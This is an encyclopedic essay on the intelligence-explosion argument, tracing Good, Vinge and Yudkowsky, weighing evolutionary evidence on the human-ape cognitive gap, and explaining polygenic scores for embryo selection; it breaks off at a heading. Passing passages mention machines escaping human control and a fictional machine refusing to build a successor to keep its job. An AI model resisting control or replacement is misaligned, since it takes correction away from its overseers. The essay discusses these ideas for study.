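# The intelligence explosion, deliberate changes to human cognition, and the limits of forecasting what follows

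## The argument and its origins

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of minds designs a more capable one. People have used their intelligence to remake almost everything around them, but that intelligence is still roughly as evolution made it. If people learned to build minds better than their own, or to improve the ones they have, the better minds could take over the job of improving minds. Some writers think the change would be as large as the one that separates humans from their ape-like ancestors. Some also think that nobody living before such a change can forecast what follows it.

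The better minds could be machines or people, though most recent writing on the subject is about machines. Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate change that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be, whether by drugs, genetic selection, brain implants or other means. A superintelligence is a mind far beyond the most capable human in nearly all intellectual work. A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities far exceed any present human's. Both terms apply whether the mind runs on neurons or on chips.

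### Von Neumann and Good

The earliest remark that writers in this field usually cite comes from *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and its effect on how people live. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam put the remark just before this one in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but did not do so here, so the phrase may be Ulam's wording of what the two friends discussed. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or improved brains.

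I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he had given at an IBM laboratory the previous December. Most of the lecture was about early artificial neural networks. Near the end, he supposed that engineers had built one good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and had set it to designing a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

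Good also thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near some "critical size", so only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that interval and give people a chance to adapt.

Six years later, Good tightened the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in the passage that others quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the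 last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Much of the force of Good's argument comes from his definition. He defines the machine as one that beats humans at every intellectual task, and designing machines is one of those tasks, so he needs no evidence that it would design machines better than humans do. But the definition does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine might design a better one by a smaller margin than the last, in which case the improvements would never stop but there would be no explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later set out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny.

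Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, and that clever people kept missing this. He did not explain the factor of two. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good did not think this was a great obstacle, because the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

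The second reply describes what writers now call recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's gains in ability increase its power to make further gains. This can happen across a line of successors or within one continuing system. It can also be slow, and people can do it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (1963) set out to increase people's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His strategy, which the Doug Engelbart Institute calls bootstrapping, was for a research team to use its results to improve the way it worked. A group that writes better software for writing software is doing this, but it need not cause an intelligence explosion, which requires the process to be fast and to improve the minds themselves.

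### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This troubled him as a novelist because an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

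Vinge (1993) made the full case ten years later in *Technological Singularity*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He argued that humanity stood on the edge of change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", caused by the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways this might happen. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might do so together. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

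Of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, only the first, an intelligent computer, does not involve humans. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 on the steady trend in hardware. He offered no such trend for the fourth, improving human intelligence through biology.

Vinge called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification, meaning the use of computers, networks and interfaces to raise human ability. The term is narrower than cognitive enhancement, which also includes drugs and genetic changes. He thought amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI, because building on a working mind ought to be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks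 on any existing written intelligence test.

Vinge's comparison with the rise of humanity was an argument as well as a measure of size. Animals can adapt and invent, he reasoned, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests designs by letting them live or die. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" trials on a model of the world in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. This is an analogy from one case, and it relies on speed, though Vinge himself doubted that speed was all that mattered. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a thousand years of dog thought, run on a fast enough machine, would produce any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in the quality of thinking, though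 he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like.

He also disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Physicists' models predict a singularity at the heart of a black hole. Vinge borrowed the idea that prediction breaks down, but not the infinity. Other writers borrowed different features of the concept, and by the 2000s people who argued about "the Singularity" were often arguing about different claims.

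Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, divided views of the technological singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He called one school *accelerating change* and associated it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive.

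The *event horizon* view, which is Vinge's sense of "singularity," holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a future produced by better minds will differ in kind. The strong version adds that one must be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

The *intelligence explosion*, an idea Yudkowsky credited to Good and himself, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises sharply until it reaches physical limits.

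Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such description, and the strong explosion claim implies that the old curve fails, because progress would then move at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. A person can hold any one of the three strong claims, but holding all of them is incoherent, and a good deal of popular writing about "the Singularity" does roughly that.

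### The argument in six steps

Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky each left part of the reasoning implicit. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Differences in cognitive design produced the gap between humans and their ape-like ancestors.
2. There is room for minds well above present humans.
3. Means exist, or people will find them, to reach that room.
4. Better minds are better at improving minds.
5. The resulting loop runs far enough and fast enough to matter.
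6. Nobody can forecast what follows.

Step 1 concerns how large the change could be. If a modest redesign of an ape's brain led to cities and spacecraft, another redesign might have an equally disproportionate effect. But a better brain may achieve less than this comparison implies if language, culture and the number of people were mostly responsible. If step 1 is wrong, the main reason to expect a change of that size is gone, though the loop in steps 4 and 5 could still operate.

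Step 2 is the least contested. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the limits of what is physically possible, and few critics rely on denying it. But the argument depends more on whether anyone can surpass human processing, which is step 3, and whether doing so once helps with further improvement.

If steps 2 and 3 hold but the loop fails, the world gains people or machines cleverer than any before them. That would be a very large event, but not a runaway. Vinge described a version of this when he imagined how he might be wrong. In his scenario, hardware performance begins to level off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the design work that further improvement needs. He thought people might look back on this period as both a golden age and an end of progress.

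Step 6 stands apart from the rest. Nick Bostrom, in *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message of 1997, wanted to keep the word "singularity" for the runaway change itself, "whether or not the end result is to some extent predictable", and to call the supposed limit on foresight "the horizon". He worried that people would use unknowability as an excuse to stop thinking. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in an online debate over Vinge's essay, allowed that later minds might be as far above humans as humans are above ants, and still expected people to predict some of what those minds would do. Both positions are compatible with steps 1 to 5 and reject step 6, at least in its absolute form. (Vinge himself, in the same debate, settled for progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.)

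Someone could just as consistently believe that forecasting will fail and that the intelligence explosion is a fantasy. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge took von Neumann's remark to mean that technological progress would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, with no smarter-than-human mind behind it. Vinge's reasons for step 6 do not require the loop either, since one superhuman mind that never improved itself would be enough to make the future hard to predict. So evidence for an explosion is not evidence that forecasting fails, and a good forecasting record would not rule out an explosion.

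The human and machine versions of the argument share most steps but differ at steps 3 and 5. At step 3, enhancing people means selecting or editing genes, altering the living brain with drugs or stimulation, or connecting it to machines. The brain already works, which was Vinge's reason for optimism, but nobody designed it, so there are no plans to work from. Improving AI means better algorithms, more training and faster chips. Engineers can copy and rewrite every part of a program, even when they don't understand why it works.

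At step 5, the human and machine versions differ in how long each turn of the loop takes. A child whose parents selected an embryo for intelligence needs some twenty years before joining a laboratory, so a century holds about five turns. Devices that work on adults would be quicker, and Yudkowsky illustrated the explosion with people with brain-computer interfaces designing the next generation of interfaces. For machines, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three loops, each with its own delay. In the first, AI improves software, and the only delay is the training of new models. In the second, AI improves chip technology. In the third, AI expands chip production, which has the longest delay because someone has to build factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, the first two loops, or all three, so the machine version can also be slow if the software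 loop is too weak by itself.

The two versions can also proceed together. Vinge expected advances in AI to help amplify human intelligence, and advances in amplification to help AI. Good, who is remembered for the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, thought that until one was built, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and computers working in very close partnership.

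## What evolution shows about changes in cognition

The first two steps of the argument are biological claims about what produced the cognitive gap between humans and their ape-like ancestors and how far cognition could improve beyond that of present humans. Fossil skulls, living apes and the physics of neurons provide relevant evidence, although fossils do not directly show how well an extinct animal could think.

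### How big the gap is

The earliest hominins (the branch of apes that led to humans after splitting from the chimpanzees' branch) had brains of around 350 millilitres, a little smaller than those of today's great apes. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives that figure and an average of 1,499 millilitres for *Homo sapiens* at its late Stone Age peak. Brain volume therefore grew about fourfold in some seven million years, and it has shrunk somewhat since that peak. Human brains are about three times the size of living great apes' brains, according to Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*.

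Hominin brains grew at an uneven rate. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, drew on fourteen earlier studies and found two long periods with little change, from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million, each followed by a period of growth. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* describes a smoother curve, in which brains grew within each species and grew faster in the later ones. The analyses disagree about the shape of the curve, but neither shows growth tapering off as brains got larger, at least until the last ten thousand years or so. Gingerich also found that the typical change from one generation to the next was almost identical to what biologists measure in field studies today. Over seven million years, or a few hundred thousand generations, ordinary rates of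 change seem to have been enough to produce the growth.

Brain volume is only a rough guide to the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that supports planning and language in people. An African elephant's brain is much bigger than a human's, but its cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons. Primates have more tightly packed neurons than other mammals. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives estimates of 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees and about 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for humans.

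Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but the ratio is uncertain. The averages in the three studies of human brains that the second paper compares were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study varied by 100% or more. The ratio to the chimpanzee estimate ranges from 1.3 to 2.6, depending on which average is used.

Despite its extra neurons, the human cortex has the same layers as the cortex of other great apes and a similar mix of cell types, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*. The front of the human brain does not seem disproportionately large either. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that only 7.6% of human cortical neurons are in the prefrontal cortex, close to the 8% in roughly equivalent areas of the mouse. The paper suggests that the most likely explanation for human abilities is simply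 the very large number of neurons.

Yudkowsky (2013) disagrees in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* because he thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the brain's algorithms, meaning how its circuits process information. He argues that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would have evolved much faster if scaling up an ape brain had been enough. Cell counts can't settle this, because two brains with the same cells can differ in how those cells connect.

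### What one gene can do

If much of the gap is a matter of quantity, a few genetic changes might explain a good part of it. The best-studied candidate is *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that only humans have. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* traces it to the partial duplication of an older gene about five million years ago. A later mutation of a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. In the fetal brain, the gene increases the number of basal progenitors, the dividing cells that produce most of the neurons in the neocortex (the main part of the cortex).

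When researchers briefly forced high activity of the gene in mouse embryos, these cells multiplied, and in half of cases the normally smooth mouse cortex folded. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, did something similar in ferrets, which then produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. But both experiments used artificially high levels of the gene, so it was unclear what a normal dose would do.

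Heide and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys, together with its own human promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when and how strongly a gene is active. This gave a dose close to the natural one. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, a review, reports that the fetal neocortex grew larger, gained upper-layer neurons and began to fold at a stage when a marmoset's is normally still smooth.

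One gene can therefore make a monkey's brain somewhat more like a human's. Heide's team studied fetuses, so the experiment could not show whether the monkeys would have been cleverer. The closest evidence on ability comes from mice. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites a line of mice that expressed the gene at a natural level, kept their larger cortex into adulthood and had better cognitive abilities.

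The dates also suggest that the gene was not enough by itself. In Gingerich's series, brains first began sustained growth two million years ago, some three million years after the duplication. The later mutation might be much younger than the duplication, which would weaken this point. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* describes a human gene and an ape gene acting together in cortical development, and notes that recent studies have implicated a number of other genes. So step 1 doesn't require redesigning the whole ape brain, but nobody has shown that a single change would be enough.

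### Did better brains get harder to evolve?

Yudkowsky argues that hominin history shows no sign of steeply falling returns on the effort put into increasing intelligence, at least up to the human level. If each gain took ten times as much effort as the one before, any attempt at an intelligence explosion would stall quickly.

On the dates Yudkowsky uses, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If returns were falling steeply, the second stretch should have been far longer. One objection is that these species are arbitrary markers, and the first stretch might contain more progress. Yudkowsky answers that the tools, campfires and throat shapes in the record look like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He is judging this by eye, which is probably the weakest part of his case.

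His argument from the brain's energy use is better. Brain tissue uses energy that a body could spend on its immune system or muscles. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If extra thinking would bring little benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy, just as someone whose house is already bright enough will spend less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in the brain's algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that greater intelligence kept improving survival and reproduction.

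Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably strengthened over time, which could have masked falling returns, so the record can't prove that returns were *rising*. But he thinks population genetics limits how far they can have fallen. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundredth as large, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to about 87,500 generations, or over two million years. If each improvement had brought so small an advantage, brains would hardly have evolved at all.

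The selection coefficient *s* measures reproduction, which is an imperfect measure of thinking. If everybody wants the cleverest available mate, a very slight advantage in intelligence could lead to many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that this sort of sexual selection would make small cognitive gains look large. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than modern people, so selection for brain size has probably not been strong in the recent past. The argument doesn't quantify the returns on a better brain. It rules out a steep fall in those returns before the human level, but not above it.

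Yudkowsky himself raises the problem of observer selection. Intelligent life might be extremely hard to evolve, but nobody exists to notice this on planets where it never appeared. People can therefore look back only on a history in which every step succeeded, however unlikely it was. He compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes longer than five hours on average, some ten hours and some a hundred. A few lucky people open all five, and their successes are spread about evenly through the five hours, so nobody could tell from their times alone which locks were the hardest.

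The same reasoning limits this problem, however. The very hard steps in a successful history should be spaced about equally, and Earth's history spans billions of years. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are too short to plausibly include a very hard step, so the period that matters for step 1 was probably about as difficult as it looks. A much earlier step, such as the origin of complex cells, could have been extremely unlikely.

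### Culture as the explanation

Comparing a city with a troop of chimpanzees mixes up several differences. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk, write and add to what earlier generations knew.

In *The cultural evolution of technology*, the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people depend on culture for technology that no one person is clever enough to invent. The Central Inuit, for example, lived in small groups through Arctic winters that averaged about 25 degrees below zero. They survived by wearing carefully tailored caribou-skin clothing and living in snow houses, which they lit and heated by burning seal fat in carved soapstone lamps. Each item depends on others. The clothes, for instance, require cured hides, needles and thread. On this view, people inherit such technology and pass it on with the occasional improvement,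 so the intelligence that produced it belongs to a long chain of people.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope, a writer on AI, points out that an animal's brain learns throughout its life and that nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes, and the next brain starts learning from scratch. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each generation could build on the previous one, and abilities would have risen sharply even if brains had stayed the same. This jump can happen only once, and a further improvement to the brain wouldn't repeat it, because humans already have culture.

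Yudkowsky argues both sides of this objection. He says that chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing skills would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual intelligence and communication depend on each other. He also doubts that humans have collected all the gains from sharing knowledge, since they cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another or make a thousand copies of their best physicist. Humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, he suggests, though he admits that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed one-off thresholds, but finds it hard to believe that all such thresholds are in the past.

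Herrmann and colleagues directly tested two explanations of how human cognition differs from that of apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes at everything by a similar margin. If humans are specialised for learning from one another, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on physical tasks and much better on social ones. The team gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and none of the participants had seen the tests before. Ten tasks were physical (space, quantities and causes) and six were social (learning from others, communication, and working out what others see or intend).

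| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

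The overall pattern is what the cultural hypothesis predicts. But a lot of the children's social advantage comes from one task, in which a child or ape watched someone solve a problem and then had to solve it. Without that task, which made up a third of the social score, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Children also did better at three of the four tasks on causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

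The chimpanzees were also mostly grown, at ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers who had already been talking for about a year and had a great deal of brain development ahead of them. Their equal performance on tasks with objects doesn't show that adult humans who grew up without culture would be no better than chimpanzees at such tasks, and nobody could ethically run the experiment needed to test this.

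The results make it hard to believe that humans are just apes with more of every cognitive ability. Cognitive design is still part of the explanation, because skill at learning from others is itself a feature of human brains, and the apes in the study did not acquire it despite growing up in close contact with people. The cultural view mainly casts doubt on the inference that because one improvement in cognition had large effects, another would too. A better brain may have mattered so much because it made culture possible, and further improvements may not make possible anything comparable.

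Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different explanation for the abruptness. He argues that evolution selected the ancestors of chimpanzees mostly for surviving and breeding as apes, and hardly at all for making tools or accumulating knowledge, so simple changes might well make a chimpanzee far better at those things. Humans are also better at the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve for, but by a much smaller margin. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates his argument, human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along. Engineers always try to make AI more useful, so Christiano expects AI to improve more smoothly.

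The argument assumes that engineers won't overlook a simple and powerful change for long. But evolution didn't select people for scientific ability either. If simple improvements to the ape brain were still available because evolution was selecting for other traits, the same may be true of the human brain.

### Why evolution might have left room

A sceptic may object that if an easy change would make people cleverer, they would have evolved it already. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and think it is often right. The brain is very complex and poorly understood. Even ordinary medicine, which only tries to restore the body's normal state, often does harm. They ask anyone who proposes an enhancement to explain why people haven't already evolved it, and describe three kinds of good explanation.

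Some of the trade-offs that shaped the human brain have changed, most clearly the one involving energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. A brain that used more energy could be fatal to a hunter-gatherer who often went short of food, but it would hardly matter to someone with plenty to eat. On a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain uses about 400, so a brain that used a quarter more would need an extra 100, about as much as a banana provides. Food has been plentiful for far too few generations for evolution to have adapted to it. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have loosened that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg test proposed enhancements by asking why evolution hasn't already produced them. They conclude that treatments to increase brain growth before birth, prolong it in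 infancy or give people more mental energy would all pass.

Passing the test removes one reason for doubt but does not mean the treatment will work. It is also unclear whether a somewhat larger brain would help much. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size is associated with only about a tenth of the variation in ability between people. Yudkowsky points out that childhood nutrition and illness might account for some of the correlation. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that the same reasoning does not remove doubts about drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy.

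The second explanation is that people want things that evolution did not select for. Mathematical talent may do little to increase how many children someone has, and von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence, had only one. But Bostrom and Sandberg say that if a change is easy and evolution didn't make it, it probably reduced fitness, and anyone using this explanation should be able to say how. Anyone who can't should suspect an undiscovered side effect.

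The third is that evolution cannot reach some designs. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal could have grown silicon chips to help its neurons. Other designs are out of reach because every small step towards them reduces fitness. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may preserve an organ people would be better off without. And some improvements haven't had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a gene with a 0.1% advantage needs 9,200 generations, about 230,000 years, to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. The genetic differences in intelligence among living people are another hint that selection is incomplete.

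These answers meet the objection in principle but also limit what to expect. Changed trade-offs and different goals allow for adjustments to the existing brain. Much larger changes are possible with designs that evolution could not reach, most of which would not be made of neurons.

### The limits of neurons

Yudkowsky estimates that human neurons fire around a hundred times a second. Anything a person does within one second, such as recognising a face, can therefore involve only about a hundred sequential steps, although billions of neurons may take part in each. An ordinary computer processor of 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day, while a brain has time for fewer than ten million.

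Signals inside the brain are slow too. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, and many fibres in the cortex are far slower. Signals in optical cable travel more than a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres. Distances are longer in a larger brain, so signals would take longer to pass between regions.

Heat also limits how much energy a brain can use. The brain's 400 kilocalories a day is about 20 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the blood must carry away. A brain that used ten times the energy would give off nearly 200 watts, about twice what a whole body produces at rest. So neither running the same neurons much harder nor adding many times more of them looks feasible in a living person.

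Skull size is the most flexible of these limits. Some people with unusually large heads were born without endangering their mothers, and a caesarean section bypasses the birth canal. But a bigger brain doesn't guarantee greater intelligence. Elephants have larger brains than humans and are less intelligent. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce a superintelligence, because people with such brains already exist.

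Within these limits a biological brain could be somewhat larger, better supplied with energy and perhaps much better organised, but not thousands of times faster. Yudkowsky thinks the scope for better organisation is large. He points out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite all the machinery they have for doing it. Pocket calculators could do this decades ago without being intelligent, so the example shows that brains are badly suited to some tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how much better at science a mind could be.

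It would be odd if the best human minds were the best possible, since minds of the same general design already differ so much that some people never manage to grasp linear algebra. Some people still doubt that minds could be significantly better than ours. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" states that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so faster minds are possible but deeper ones are not. This resembles the result in computing that any universal computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a patient person with endless paper could work through a simulation of von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because a person can follow the steps without grasping the subject.

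### What "comparable to the gap" could mean

Vinge and others expect a change comparable to the rise of humans, but they rarely say how to measure it. The simplest test is anatomical and requires three times the brain volume or twice the cortical neurons of the previous kind of mind. Although this is easy to check in a person, it is meaningless for a computer program. A being with an enormous brain but ordinary abilities would also pass the test.

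A second version of the comparison looks at what humans and apes have achieved, such as moon landings and termite-fishing sticks. This gap is dramatic, but its size depends heavily on when one looks. Human brains had reached their greatest average size by the late Stone Age, before there were farms, cities or writing. An observer then would have found the gap impressive but hardly world-changing. Most of what people now think of as the difference between humans and apes came tens of thousands of years later, from brains that were no larger. Anyone who expects a better mind to bring a similar transformation within a few years needs a reason to think the delay would be shorter next time. One possible reason is that the new minds would start with everything humans already know.

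A fairer test would hold culture constant by giving equal numbers of ordinary and improved minds the same education, tools and time, then comparing what each group could learn to do. Chimpanzees cannot learn even the beginnings of algebra, however much teaching they get. To show a comparable difference, the improved minds would have to routinely master subjects that the most able ordinary people cannot learn even with patient teaching. Higher scores on familiar exams would not be enough. Researchers could run this test on enhanced people or on machines. The improved minds might turn out to be only quicker and more accurate at things people already understand, which would still be valuable but a smaller change than the one that separates humans from apes.

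## Raising intelligence through genetic selection and editing

Step 3 of the argument requires a way to produce minds well above those of present humans. People already differ genetically in ways that affect how well they think, and evolution has not removed those differences, so inherited changes can draw on them. Parents can use this variation by choosing among embryos, and might one day use it by editing an embryo's DNA. Companies already sell embryo selection, but its effects are small. The methods that might have very large effects all depend on laboratory techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

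### What IQ measures

An IQ test combines several kinds of task, such as completing patterns, defining words and repeating lists of numbers. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call whatever the tasks have in common general cognitive ability, or *g*. Test designers set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people therefore score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145.

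The IQ scale ranks people against each other, so someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have 40% more of anything than someone with an IQ of 100, and a score far above that of anyone ever tested has no agreed meaning.

IQ also leaves out traits that a scientist or engineer needs, such as curiosity and persistence. *Socioeconomic Differences in Cognitive Ability Across Childhood and Adolescence* treats self-control and openness to experience as separate from cognitive ability but related to it, and notes that openness also predicts how well people do in education. Geneticists who study cognitive ability don't all measure the same thing, either. *Relationship between cognitive abilities and mental health* draws on three large genetic studies that each defined ability differently, because each pooled results from different tests. So a child whose parents chose an embryo for a high predicted IQ would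 probably do a little better on tests, but might not be any better at designing minds.

### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a prediction of a trait from the summed small effects of many genetic variants. To build one, researchers read the DNA of several hundred thousand people at a large number of positions where people commonly differ. For each variant, they estimate how much higher or lower people score on average for each copy they carry. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of each variant, so the score for one person is

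score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where *x* is the number of copies of a variant and *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. The effects are tiny. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, put them at less than about 1% of a trait's standard deviation, which for IQ would be 0.15 points.

Researchers judge a score by how much of the variation between people it explains. A score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.32 with IQ, so it is informative about large groups but predicts any one person's IQ poorly.

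Most of the variants in a score probably don't affect the brain themselves. They are markers that lie close to variants that do, and people usually inherit the two together. Which markers go with which variants depends on a population's history, so a score built from one population works less well in another. Studies have mostly used people of European ancestry. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by a group that studies embryo screening, warns that scores for IQ work considerably worse in other populations.

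Scores are also less accurate for comparing siblings than for comparing unrelated people. Parents shape a child's home as well as passing on genes, so if some variants make parents more likely to read to their children, a score will pick up the effect of the reading as well as any direct effect of the genes. Scores also partly reflect ancestry, and people of similar ancestry often live in the same places and have similar incomes. Siblings share their parents and their ancestry, so none of this helps to tell one sibling from another. A couple's embryos are siblings, so choosing among them depends on a score's accuracy between siblings.

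Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 white British children from infancy. Their polygenic score explained almost none of the variation in cognitive ability in infancy, a modest amount in childhood, and 12% by early adulthood. It explained 15% of the variation in a common factor they extracted from tests at different ages. These figures do not come from comparing siblings, so the score is probably less accurate for choosing among embryos.

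Nucleus Genomics, an American embryo-screening company, claims a higher figure. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company states in a white paper that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, using their results on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

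That 19% includes an upward adjustment for the test's unreliability. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because a noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is, but its size depends heavily on how noisy the company assumed the test to be. If only 60% of the variation in test results reflected real differences in ability, for example, the unadjusted figure would be about 11%. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 4.9% as the accuracy of existing scores for IQ.

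### Choosing among embryos

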